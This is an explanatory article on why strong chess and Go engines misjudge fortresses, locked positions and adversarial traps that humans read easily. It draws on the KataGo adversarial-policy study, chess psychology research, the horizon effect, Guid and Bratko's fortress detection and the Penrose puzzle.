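# Superhuman chess and Go engines that fail positions humans find easy

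## How game engines choose moves and what makes a position easy

An engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game. The best chess and Go engines have long been superhuman, meaning that they beat the strongest people in ordinary play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. Later engines are much stronger than either, but they still misjudge certain positions, including some that a club player or even a beginner would read correctly.

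*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) analyses a game between KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and a program that loses to amateurs. KataGo played Black at a setting that would beat top professionals. Before the tenth move it estimated its winning chances at above 90%, and a strong human in the same position would also have had a large advantage. Over more than a hundred moves, White then slowly surrounded a big black group in the top left of the board. Simple moves would have saved the group until White's move 189, and the team's Go expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo didn't find one, and it lost the group and the game.

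### The rules that matter

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can answer. During the game, players also keep count of material, the pieces each side has left. Extra material usually wins, but the rules give the weaker side some ways to avoid losing. Under the Laws of Chess of the international federation, FIDE (2022), the game is immediately drawn by stalemate if the player to move has no legal move and the king is not under attack. The fifty-move rule gives a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a player with an advantage has to make progress eventually. Chess also forbids passing, so a player can be in zugzwang, a position in which every legal move does harm.

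In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround empty territory. Stones never move once placed. The British Go Association's *How to Play* defines a stone's liberties as the empty points directly next to it along the lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a string and share their liberties. A string with one liberty left is in atari, and if the opponent fills that liberty, the whole string comes off the board.

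A player may not put a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. An eye is an empty space inside a group. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and cannot legally fill the first. A group that cannot make two eyes and cannot escape is usually dead. Players often leave dead stones on the board until the end of the game, so the number of stones each player has there is a poor guide to who is ahead.

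### How an engine picks a move

An engine needs an evaluation, which estimates who is winning, and a search through possible continuations. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, builds a simple evaluation that gives 100 points for a pawn, 310 for a knight, 320 for a bishop, 500 for a rook and 900 for a queen, with small corrections for where each piece stands. A knight on a good central square, for example, counts 330. The score is White's total minus Black's. In one position Klein tests, White can give checkmate on the next move, but the function returns −55, about half a pawn in Black's favour, because it doesn't account for threats.

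The engine finds threats by searching. It lists its legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some fixed depth. The resulting positions form a tree, and each position is called a node. The engine evaluates the positions at the bottom of the tree and passes the scores upward, assuming that White always picks the highest score available and Black the lowest.

Alpha-beta search gets the same result while examining fewer positions. Suppose the engine has established that White's first candidate move guarantees a score of 10. It then finds a Black reply to the second candidate that brings the score down to 0. The engine can skip Black's other replies to that second move, since White already has a better option. In the checkmate position, at a depth of three half-moves (one move by one player each), Klein's program visited 46,828 nodes without this shortcut and 9,050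 with it.

That saving doesn't affect the engine's choice of move, but the depth limit can. If the search stops just after a queen has taken a defended knight, the evaluation counts the extra knight but not the recapture that wins the queen. Engines avoid this error by following captures until the position is quiet, but they can still miss slower threats beyond the last move they examine. Some other shortcuts rely on guesses that are nearly always right. One drops a line if a player would stand badly even after making two moves in a row. This relies on an extra move always helping, which isn't true in zugzwang, where any move makes the player's position worse.

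This approach failed at Go for decades. Klein cites estimates that a chess position has about 35 legal moves on average and a Go position about 250. At those averages, four half-moves produce roughly 1.5 million lines in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Nobody had a quick way to evaluate the Go positions at the end of those lines either, because that requires working out which groups are dead.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores some moves more than others. It builds its tree through repeated simulations, each of which starts at the current position and walks down the tree, preferring moves that have done well but sometimes choosing moves it has hardly tried. At the bottom it adds a new position, estimates the result there, and updates the average at every node on the way back up. If a node has an average of 0.4 after five visits and the new estimate is 0.1, the average becomes (0.4 × 5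 + 0.1) / 6 = 0.35. When time runs out, the engine usually plays the move with the most visits. The number of visits per move is therefore the normal measure of how much such an engine has searched.

Early programs got their estimates by playing random moves to the end of the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, instead uses a neural network with two outputs, as described in *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023). The policy output gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses to decide where to look first. The value output predicts the result of the game from the position and replaces the random playouts. KataGo has the same arrangement. Either output can cause errors. A good move with a very low probability gets few visits, and a wrong value feeds into the average of every node above it.

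Both engines learn by self-play. The network starts with random settings and plays against itself, running a search before each move. After a game, training shifts the value network's predictions towards the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, in chess) and shifts the policy network towards the moves that the search ranked highly. The next search starts from better guesses. KataGo had played more than 56 million games against itself by the time Wang and colleagues attacked it. But self-play corrects the network only on positions that arise in its own games, or on positions similar enough for the correction to generalise.

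### What a rating measures

Players and engines both have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score between them. If one side is rated D points higher, its expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a gap of 240 rating points, D/400 is 0.6 and 10^(−0.6) is about 0.25, so E is 1/1.25, or 0.80. The stronger side should score four points out of five. Wang and colleagues use the relation in reverse to convert AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol into a lead of 240 rating points.

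They also estimate KataGo's rating on the scale for human professionals, using a fairly long chain of matches between programs. When it plays straight from the policy network, without search, its rating is about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, its rating is about 4,500. The top human at the time was rated 3,845 and, by the rating formula, would score about two points on average in a hundred games against the 512-visit version.

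KataGo's rating does not show that it is better in every position, because a rating is an average over the positions that come up in games. Suppose an engine that scores exactly half against an equal opponent starts losing every game in which one particular kind of position arises. If that happens once in 10,000 games, its score falls from 0.5 to 0.49995, which the rating formula converts into a loss of about 0.03 points. That is too small to notice on any rating list, but an opponent who knows how to reach the position could win nearly every game.

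Chess puzzles show the same unevenness. Zahavy and colleagues gave Stockfish 15, a leading chess engine, 20 minutes per move on five sets of puzzles. It solved more than 99% of two large sets, but only 51% and 57% of two smaller sets of positions that trick engines. The comparison is a bit unfair, because people had picked the positions in the smaller sets for being hard for computers, and Stockfish had already been used to check the solutions in the large sets. The percentages also don't measure how often such positions occur in play.

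### Measuring what is easy

Zahavy and colleagues write that humans can solve most of the puzzles that confuse engines, and the remark about a few months' practice in the KataGo game is a similar judgement. Both judgements are reasonable and come from people who know the games, but testing them requires a definition of "easy".

The simplest measure of how easy a position is for humans is the share of players who find the right move. This share means little unless the players' level is also given, because a puzzle that 90% of masters solve may be hopeless for beginners. Guessing can also inflate the share. If only two moves are legal and one is right, players who choose at random will still find it about half the time.

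Ratings solve the first problem. Chess websites treat each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle. If the player solves it, the player's rating rises and the puzzle's falls. If the player fails, the reverse happens. The puzzle's rating settles near that of players who solve it half the time. By the same arithmetic as before, a player rated 240 points above the puzzle should solve it about four times out of five.

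When nearly everyone solves a set of puzzles, the time people take can show which ones are harder. A quick answer doesn't always mean a puzzle is easy, because people who miss the point often answer quickly. Timing only correct answers helps, although the people who solve a hard puzzle are stronger players than those who solve an easy one, and they may well be faster too.

A natural measure of how hard a position is for an engine is the amount of search it needs to find a correct move. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost, each at the last moment when correct play would still have won. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose wrongly in all ten. It found a winning move in two at 5,000 visits and in eight at 500,000. Their Go expert had picked the positions by hand, so the counts are weak evidence about Go in general, but they can be used to sort the ten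 from easier to harder for KataGo.

A ranking like this is a difficulty order, a list of positions from easiest to hardest for a given kind of player, human or machine. Visits and solve rates have no common unit, so 50,000 visits can't be called more or less difficult than a 40% solve rate, but ranks can be compared. If people and an engine mostly agree on the order and differ only in how far up the list they get, the engine is just the better player. A blind spot, by contrast, is a recognisable class of positions that the engine misjudges far more than its strength would suggest. These positions sit near the hard end of the engine's order, wherever people place them.

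### Wrong evaluations, wrong moves and exploitable weaknesses

People use "the engine fails here" for several different faults, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

An engine can have a wrong evaluation and still play correctly. Zahavy and colleagues show a chess position in which White has only two legal moves, both with the king, and both lead to a draw. They had trained a version of AlphaZero on a reduced budget, and its value network predicted a White win after either move. Search lowered the estimate to a draw, but either move would have been correct without it. An error that raises the score of every available move by the same amount doesn't change which move the engine chooses. The error can cause a mistake earlier in the game, when the engine chooses this supposed win over a real one. It also misleads anyone who uses the engine for analysis.

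A wrong move from a given position is a more serious fault. In another puzzle from the same set, White draws by moving the king to a neighbouring light square, and every other move loses. The policy network gave all the legal moves the same probability. The value network predicted a win for White and the search predicted a loss, so the engine had no sound basis for choosing a drawing move. KataGo's errors in the ten Go positions were also wrong moves.

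An opponent might not be able to exploit either fault, because the position might never arise. Lan and colleagues found in 2022 that KataGo, at fewer than 50 visits, could make mistakes after they added two specially chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that KataGo would have had to play a poor move earlier to reach such a position, and that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win.

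Proving that an opponent can bring about a weakness at will requires whole games, played from the start, in which the engine chooses all its own moves. Wang and colleagues also provide this evidence. Their Go expert studied the attacking program's method, which is to lure the engine into forming a closed ring of stones and then capture the ring. The expert then tried it without computer help against a KataGo bot, the strongest bot on the KGS Go server at the time, and won 14 games out of 15. To lose this way, the bot had to choose a series of moves that led into the trap, each of which its search had rated above the alternatives.

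## How human experts read a board, 1946 to the 1990s

Klein's simple chess program visited 9,050 positions to look three half-moves ahead. A grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes may mention only 35 moves, and will choose a far better move. Psychologists were studying how people manage this before chess programs existed, and their explanation may also explain why people understand some positions that engines misjudge.

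### Thinking aloud

*Thought and Choice in Chess* (De Groot, 1978) describes experiments that De Groot ran between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player. He first published them in Dutch in 1946. He showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move, as if at a tournament board. The players included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, as well as other grandmasters and a range of weaker players.

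De Groot found that the masters didn't calculate deeper, as he had expected them to. For one position he compared five grandmasters with five experts, strong players just below master level. Each grandmaster's deepest line averaged 6.8 half-moves, against 6.6 for the experts. The grandmasters considered 4.2 different first moves on average and the experts 3.4. The grandmasters took an average of 9.6 minutes and the experts 12.8, though much of that gap comes from one expert who took 22 minutes.

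The grandmasters chose much better moves than the experts, however. De Groot gave four of the grandmasters' moves a 9 and the fifth a 7, while no expert's move got more than a 6. He judged that four of the grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game, and that all five experts had given up a winning position.

A sample of ten players and one position is too small to rule out a real difference in depth. The experts' deepest lines ranged from 3 to 10 half-moves, so an average over five players is rough. But a difference of 0.2 half-moves hardly explains such a gap in quality. De Groot attributed the gap to experience, which lets a grandmaster recognise the kind of position and so know at once where to look.

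If that is right, the difference should show within seconds. In 1944 de Groot tested this on four people: Euwe, himself, a former champion of Utrecht and a weaker player. They saw each position for 2 to 15 seconds, then described or rebuilt it from memory. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the available points, the Utrecht champion 68% and the weaker player 51%. The test had only one player per level, and de Groot was one of his own subjects, but the gaps are large.

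After looking at a 22-piece position for five seconds, Euwe placed every piece correctly, though he inferred one of them rather than remembering it. He knew that the black king had no free square, so something had to be standing next to it, and he concluded that it was a knight. He had also noticed one promising move, which turned out to be the only one that won. De Groot found that the two stronger players often had a better memory of what the pieces could and couldn't do than of where they stood.

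### Chunks

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master (Hans Berliner), a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. In middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players placed only two or three correctly, and the master did slightly worse than the beginner.

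Chase and Simon proposed that the master, whose memory wasn't better in general, stored a position as a handful of chunks, familiar patterns of pieces that an expert recalls as one unit. A random position contains few of these patterns, so his advantage disappears.

Chase and Simon used an easier task to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players copied a position onto an empty board beside it, looking back at the original as often as they liked. Chase and Simon assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance. Players usually placed pieces from the same glance within two seconds of each other, but when they looked back between pieces, the gap averaged about three seconds. In the memory test, the researchers therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk.

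They then checked whether the pieces in each group were related in chess terms. When a player put down two pieces within two seconds, the pieces were usually related in several ways. One might defend the other, for example, or they might be neighbouring pawns of the same colour. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one about as often as chance would predict.

By this measure, the first chunk the master recalled from a middlegame position contained 3.8 pieces on average, against 2.4 for the beginner. Most of the chunks were ordinary. Of the master's 77, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour, and 47 included a pawn chain. The master averaged 7.7 chunks per position and the beginner 5.3, which went against the theory that everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group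 chunks into something larger, or that he was deducing some pieces from his knowledge of chess, as Euwe had.

### Templates

The textbook claim that skill makes no difference to the recall of random positions isn't quite right. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments with exposures of ten seconds or less. The strongest group remembered more of the random positions than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own study. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand tries. Most of the experiments had been too small to detect the effect individually.

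A player rated 400 points higher recalls about one more piece from a random position and about five more from a real one. Gobet and Simon argue that chunking should produce this slight advantage on random positions, because someone who knows a great many patterns will occasionally find one that has come up by chance.

Experiments that showed players several boards in a row posed a bigger problem for the original theory. In Gobet and Simon's *Templates in chess memory* (1996), one master trained himself to reproduce up to nine positions, with as many as 160 pieces in the right place. If short-term memory holds about seven chunks, each would have to contain some 23 pieces, which is nearly a whole board and far more than in the chunks Chase and Simon had measured.

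Gobet and Simon proposed that chunks a player meets often grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots that the player can fill in quickly. For example, the core might be the pawns and castled king of a familiar opening, with a slot for a bishop's square. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes a computer model that learns templates from a large set of positions. It also describes a continuing debate over whether templates explain the experts' advantage.

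### Planning in a locked position

Gobet (1997), in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, suggests that templates help players know what to do in a position as well as remember it, because players can search among templates as well as among moves. A player can decide what kind of position would be good to reach before working out how to reach it. De Groot's subjects sometimes did something similar when they reported a plan after a few seconds' look, such as marching the king to a certain square.

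This is abstract planning, in which the player picks a goal and then checks only the moves that are relevant to it. It works especially well when the pawns have locked the board. In the constructed position below, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (K for king, R for rook, P for pawn). White moves up the board, and it is White's turn.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . k . . .
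6  . . . . . . . .
5  p . p . p . p .
4  P p P p P p P p
3  . P . P . P . P
2  . . . . K . . .
1  R . . . . . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has two extra rooks, which Klein's simple evaluation would count as an advantage of about ten pawns. White has 20 legal moves and Black has 8. At that rate, two moves by each side produce about 25,600 lines, and three moves by each side produce about 4 million. Alpha-beta search would skip many of them, but White would still be two rooks ahead at the end of nearly all the lines it examined. The search would find a draw under the fifty-move rule only after 100 half-moves.

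A person can instead ask how White could ever get in. Pawns move straight ahead and capture diagonally, and no pawn here can move because each has an enemy pawn directly in front of it and nothing to capture. The white king would have to pass through a3, c3, e3 or g3, the gaps on the third row, and black pawns guard all four. White's own pawns block the rooks on every column. White can offer a rook on one of the guarded squares, but Black doesn't have to take it. White also can't put Black in zugzwang, where every available move does damage, because the black king has 24 squares to move among and no white piece can attack any of them. The position is therefore a draw however long the game lasts, and a person can work this out in about a dozen steps.

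A player with a plan still has to calculate. Suppose White has a bishop on d2 in place of the rook on h1. The bishop can capture the pawn on b4. If the a-pawn recaptures, White's own a-pawn can advance and become a queen, protected by the remaining rook all the way. If the c-pawn recaptures, White gets a free c-pawn and an open column for the rook. By Klein's values White has 180 points less material than before, but the position is now winning instead of drawn, which a player who looked no further than the locked pawns would miss.

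### What chunks and plans predict

Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, draws the usual contrast between human experts, who have much richer knowledge of the game, and computers, which search far faster. The contrast is less clear-cut for neural engines, which also learn patterns. The natural explanation for why engines fail positions that people find easy is that people recognize something familiar in the position and know a plan that settles it, while the engine would have to search for far too long.

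This explanation makes testable predictions. How hard people find a position should depend much more on how familiar it is than on how many moves a search would need. Strong players should do much better than weak ones on common kinds of blockade, but their lead should shrink when the blockade is bizarre, as it does for memory of random positions. People should also tend to mistakenly trust a familiar pattern when one detail has changed, like the bishop on d2.

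Another prediction is that a strong player should play only modestly worse with less time to think, since recognition is quick. Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) gives some evidence for this, reporting that a top grandmaster who faced about six grandmasters at once, with little time for each move, performed only slightly below his tournament rating. But fast play still allows some calculation, and a result over whole games doesn't show how he judged any particular kind of position.

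### The case for calculation

Later work found larger differences in search between stronger and weaker players than de Groot had. In 2004, Campitelli and Gobet gave players complex positions, and the stronger players searched deeper, worked faster and generated more positions. This fits de Groot's remark that a master can calculate further when a position demands it, but it also means that the near-equal depths he found do not hold for chess players in general.

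In a Ljubljana study, Bratko, Hristova and Guid challenged the emphasis on patterns more directly. They used tactical problems, which require finding a forcing sequence of moves, and split the solving into the two stages of de Groot's model. The player first notices motifs, features that hint at a promising idea, and then calculates whether the idea works. Calculation separated successful players from unsuccessful ones better than knowledge of patterns did.

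Hartman and Bratko (2025) note in *Pattern or Calculation?* that the study's main limitation is that all the participants, who were rated between 1,845 and 2,279, spotted the large majority of the motifs. Motif recognition therefore can't explain why some of them did better than others, even if they all needed it. Hartman and Bratko planned to repeat the test with about 30 players rated 1,000 to 1,800, and they expected motif recognition to matter more in that group. An experiment with novices by Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues seems to support that expectation, to judge from PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development*.

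Another reply is that the kind of problem matters. A tactical problem has a sequence of moves that works, and a player who calculates well enough will find it. The locked position above is a fortress, where the side with less material draws because the opponent can't break in. No sequence of moves wins against a fortress, but calculating one failed attempt after another never proves that the next will fail. So the players who are best at tactical problems aren't necessarily the best at recognising fortresses.

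This is a good reason not to apply the Ljubljana result to fortresses, but it isn't evidence that chunks and plans explain how people judge them. A direct test would give players of different strengths a mixture of sound fortresses and near-copies with a hidden breakthrough. If players rely mainly on recognition, they should accept the sound fortresses quickly and often be fooled by the copies. If they rely mainly on calculation, the players who solve tactical problems best should also be the ones who find the breakthrough.

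## Fortresses and the limits of search, 1973 to 2017

Hans Berliner, the master in Chase and Simon's memory test, was also a computer scientist who wrote chess programs. The best programs of the early 1970s looked about five half-moves ahead and played slightly worse than the average tournament player. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Berliner traced some of their worst errors to the way they stopped searching and named this fault the horizon effect.

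### The horizon effect

A program that searches to a fixed depth ignores anything that happens beyond that depth. It may therefore choose moves that only delay a loss past that point, even if those moves give up material. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) gives an example in which a black pawn on b5 attacks a white bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black pushes another pawn to c4 and takes the bishop on the next move.

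Suppose the program looks three half-moves ahead and then follows captures until the position is quiet. If White retreats the bishop at once, the search shows that the bishop is lost. But White can first push a pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. Black takes the pawn, and White retreats the bishop to b3. That makes three half-moves, so the program now examines only captures and misses pawn to c4, the non-capturing move that traps the bishop. The score therefore shows the loss of a pawn instead of a bishop, and the program pushes its pawn to e5.

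One move later the bishop is still in trouble. Friedel (2020) explains in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* that the program will next give up a rook for a bishop to put off the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this five or six times in a row and turn a good position into a hopeless one.

Some programmers extended the chosen line by two more half-moves to check that the threat was gone. Berliner objected that this catches only threats that take one move to carry out, and that pushing the horizon further would never be an adequate cure. The computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect in 1992, in an article that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes. UC Irvine's *Which nodes to search?* (1999) recommends varying the search depth and searching further in lines where a player is giving away a pawn.

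Deeper and more flexible search has helped a great deal. Friedel describes a position in which programs of the early 1980s would give away four pawns to save a doomed rook, and so draw a game they should have won. A modern engine won easily from the same position, even when he limited it to a thousandth of a second per move.

Berliner's thesis also describes a fault that deeper search does less to fix. In one endgame, White is a pawn ahead and can win by walking the king around the left edge of the board. A program searching five half-moves ahead would move its king to the most central square, because its evaluation favors central kings. It would then have to move the king away again, because it would find no better move. Berliner adds that one more pawn for each side, on b4 and b5, would make the position a draw. White would still be a pawn ahead, so counting pawns would not distinguish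 the two positions.

### Why depth doesn't help against a fortress

Berliner's altered endgame is a fortress, like the locked position in which White has two extra rooks and no way through. Arithmetic explains why search fails in such positions. Suppose an engine's evaluation is the material balance, M, plus corrections for piece placement that never total more than half a pawn. If neither side can force a profitable capture or promotion, M is the same at the end of every line that matters. The search takes maximums and minimums of numbers that all lie between M − 0.5 and M + 0.5, so its result must lie in that range too, whether it covers four half-moves or forty.

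Only the drawing rules can bring the score to zero. Engines count a repeated position as a draw, but the stronger side can avoid repetition for a long time by moving its pieces into new arrangements. The search usually ends long before the fifty-move rule applies, and any spare pawn move restarts the count.

In the horizon effect, an engine misses an important event just beyond the point where its search stops, so a deeper search will find it. In a fortress, the stronger side can't make progress at any depth, so the engine would need some other way to determine that progress is impossible.

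The wrong score does most harm before the fortress is complete, when it can lead an attacker to exchange a winning position for a fortress or a defender to miss the chance to build one. ChessBase India's *Unique case where humans can still trump computers at chess!* gives the moves of a study in which the defender builds a fortress. White gives up a bishop with check, then pushes four pawns in turn, each with check, while the black king retreats and captures another piece. White's sixth move, with a fifth pawn, completes a wall that Black cannot cross. The sequence takes only 11 half-moves, which a modern engine can easily search, but an evaluation based on material would put White even further behind at the end than at the start.

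Strong players can miss these chances too. Quality Chess' *Chasing the unachievable* discusses a 2012 rapid game in which grandmaster Viktor Bologan resigned against Alexander Grischuk. Bologan could have given up his queen for a bishop and put his rook on e6, after which the white king could never have crossed the e-file. So people may find it much easier to recognise a finished fortress than to think of one they still have to build.

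### A flat score as a warning sign

In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) proposed detecting fortresses from the engine's scores. In a winning position, the score should rise as the search gets deeper, because each extra move of search brings the engine closer to its next gain. The score should level off if the position is a fortress. Guid had already argued in his 2010 thesis that scores should move steadily towards the final result as depth increases.

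Guid and Bratko first showed that a high score doesn't help an engine win if the score never changes. They tested Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated chess program of 2006, on one of the simplest endgames, king and rook against a lone king. With a search of four half-moves or more, the program gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, unless its search reached checkmate. They then had it play from 100 positions in which perfect play would give checkmate in 16 moves. With a search of ten half-moves, it failed to win 19 of the games within the fifty-move limit, and its wins took 32 moves on average. With a search of only two half-moves, its scores rose as the game went on, and it won every game in far fewer moves.

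Their main fortress example comes from an endgame manual by the Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky. White's knight can take Black's queen, and every leading program they tried took it. Black recaptures with a pawn and soon gives up a different pawn to seal the board. White then has a queen against a bishop but cannot break through. White should instead leave the black queen alone and bring the king and knight round to win a pawn on a5. That plan takes seven quiet moves before White wins anything, so a search rates the immediate capture far higher. Here the wrong evaluation leads to a wrong move, which turns a win into a draw.

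Once the fortress was in place, Rybka's score for White stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. In another of Dvoretsky's fortresses, the scores of the five best moves were nearly identical from depth 9 onwards. Guid and Bratko take this as a second sign of a fortress, since no move achieves more than any other.

Guid and Bratko then ran Houdini 1.5a, another top engine, and newer versions of Rybka on 12 positions that Dvoretsky classes as fortresses. In all 12, both engines' scores levelled off at some depth and stayed practically the same up to depth 20. Houdini's scores varied slightly, but much less than they would expect in a won position.

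A flat score doesn't prove that a position is a draw, however. In another of their examples, White can win by sacrificing two of its last three pawns, pushing one to g4 and then another to f5 or h5, depending on how Black captures. Yet White seems unable to get through, and the scores of the top-ranked moves stay flat up to depth 20. In its normal mode, Rybka did not recommend the first pawn move even at depth 30.

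Guid and Bratko found the winning move by making Rybka calculate an exact score for every legal move. Alpha-beta search normally skips this work, and engines also tend to search less deeply after moves that look bad. The winning move, pawn to g4, started well behind the others, but its score kept rising as Rybka searched deeper, and from depth 17 it was Rybka's first choice. Guid and Bratko suggest that when the best move's score stops rising, a player should have the engine score every move and look for one that is still improving. On their computer, scoring all the moves to depth 12 took less than ten seconds.

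The evidence for the method is thin. Even if the 12 positions were a random sample of fortresses, 12 successes would be compatible with a method that misses about one fortress in five. The experiment also had no matching set of won positions with similar material, so it can't show how often the method would mistake a win for a fortress. It clearly can make this mistake, since the breakthrough position and the rook endgame both had flat scores and were both winning. Guid and Bratko never state how small a change counts as "practically the same". They call the method semi-automatic and leave a precise algorithm and a larger test to future work. They recommend it mainly for correspondence chess, where a player has time to investigate a suspicious score.

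### Penrose's position

In March 2017, the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and challenged readers to save the game for White, who moves first.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White (capital letters) has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen (q), two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but only the bishops can move. Black's own pieces and the white pawns block everything else, and the white pawn on c6 stops the black king from moving to b7.

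All three bishops stand on dark squares, so they can never attack a light square. White's king is on a light square and can always step diagonally to another. White therefore never has to move a pawn, and Black can never give checkmate. White could lose only by capturing a rook or by pushing the c6 pawn at the wrong time, which would let Black's pieces out.

The engines' scores wrongly showed Black far ahead. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that Fritz 13 put Black ahead by 31.72 pawns and Houdini 5 by 24.91. In *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, Doggers reports that Stockfish 8 put Black ahead by 28 pawns after five minutes.

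The number of bishops matters because it affects how long Black can avoid repeating a position. Fritz 13 gave the right score within seconds when ChessBase's co-founder, Frederic Friedel, removed two of the bishops, but it didn't find the draw in a reasonable time when he removed only one.

Penrose had used a similar example years earlier to argue that human understanding is not a kind of computation. His book *Shadows of the Mind* describes a chess computer that failed to recognise that a barrier of pawns meant a draw, according to a 2001 review of the book in *Plus*. The book then discusses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose concludes that mathematicians can grasp truths no computer could reach, and suggests that quantum processes in brain cells make this possible.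 The institute hoped to scan the brains of people who solved the chess puzzle quickly, to see what happens at the moment of insight.

Chess players replied that an engine playing White has no trouble drawing. Penrose accepted this. In an explanation quoted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), he says that Fritz and Stockfish "played correctly and achieved a draw" but maintains that they didn't understand the position.

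The engines can do this because they only need to rank White's moves correctly. White has four legal king moves, and all four draw. The pawn moves lose, which a short search is enough to show. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a forum thread started by zenpawn, Dann Corbit posted the output of several engines. Komodo 10 initially ranked a rook capture first, but by depth 4 it had switched to a king move. At depth 15 it found that capturing the other rook would allow a forced checkmate. It still scored the king moves at about 29 pawns down, but every alternative scored worse. A program with an extremely shallow search might well take a rook and lose. Friedel suspected that some very old engines would, though he hadn't tested any.

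The institute's claim that the position would overwhelm all the computing power on Earth is also wrong. In the same thread, the programmer H. G. Muller points out that a program could first work out which pieces can never move, and then solve what remains as three bishops against a king. There are fewer than 650,000 ways to place three dark-squared bishops and a king on the board, even counting each arrangement twice, once for each side to move. Muller estimates that a computer could solve them all in about a tenth of a second.

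The position shows that the engines of 2017 did not account for blockades in their evaluations. It isn't evidence that a program couldn't do so, because the human argument for the draw is a short list of facts about which squares each piece can reach, and a program can check these as well as a person can.

Corbit's output also gives mixed support to Guid and Bratko's method. One engine's score stayed at −27.98 from depth 17 to depth 63, while the number of positions it had examined grew from about 156,000 to 592 million. Houdini's score stayed at −25.03 from depth 18 to depth 48. But Komodo's score for Black rose from 29.14 pawns at depth 18 to 33.13 at depth 53, even though the position was a dead draw. Anyone using the method would need to decide how much of a rise to ignore, and the right amount might differ between engines.

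### Playing against the engine's weakness

Players learned to exploit these faults, which became known as anti-computer play. Friedel describes an early example from 1983, against a commercial chess computer called the CC Sensory 9. Friedel, playing White, had a king and a bishop, and a black knight was trapped in the corner next to his king. Taking the knight at once would lose, because Black's king would escort its pawns up the board, so Friedel moved his king away instead. The computer could have won by abandoning the knight, but it gave up one pawn and then another to push the knight's loss past its search horizon, and the game was a draw.

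That trick depended on a very shallow search and stopped working as computers got faster. Locking the pawns stayed useful for much longer because it forces both sides to rely on slow plans. Garry Kasparov used this approach in the third game of his match against the program X3D Fritz in New York in November 2003. By move 12, four pairs of pawns stood head to head across the left and centre of the board. Kasparov won a pawn on the left and slowly brought up more pieces there. Fritz's natural plan was to attack on the other side by advancing its f-pawn, but it never moved that pawn and mostly shuffled its pieces. Its operators resigned after 45 moves. The match ended in a 2–2 draw, so the approach was not a reliable way to win.

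Kasparov's position wasn't a fortress, since he broke in. But in both cases the material count changes too slowly for search to guide the engine, or doesn't change at all. A locked position gives a human with a good plan time to carry it out.

Some programs lost Penrose's position as Black. According to Penrose, a few programs set to a low skill level avoided repeating moves because their scores showed Black winning. They gave up their bishops one by one until the white pawn on c6 could promote to a queen. He adds that this took trickery and a lot of patience, and the stronger settings of Fritz and Stockfish drew. Friedel thought that White could win only if Black practically helped.

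### Why engine authors left the problem alone

Engine developers knew about fortresses and had ideas for handling them. In the forum thread *Endgame fortress handling*, Tsvetkov proposed that in endgames with few pieces, an engine should call the position a draw if one side is more than three pawns ahead but its score hasn't risen by more than half a pawn in ten moves. The rule was meant to make scores look more sensible to people. He didn't expect it to make engines stronger, and thought it might lower their ratings by up to half a point. He recalled that a broader rule, which gradually lowered the score when neither side made progress, had failed its tests when a developer tried it in Stockfish.

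One objection is that checking for fortresses would slow engines down. In the comments on the Quality Chess article, a reader estimates that a general check would make each evaluation take about ten times as long. An amateur engine author agrees that the engine would play fortresses better and everything else worse. Neither speaks for a leading engine team. Another commenter doubts that checking only for well-known fortresses would affect playing strength much.

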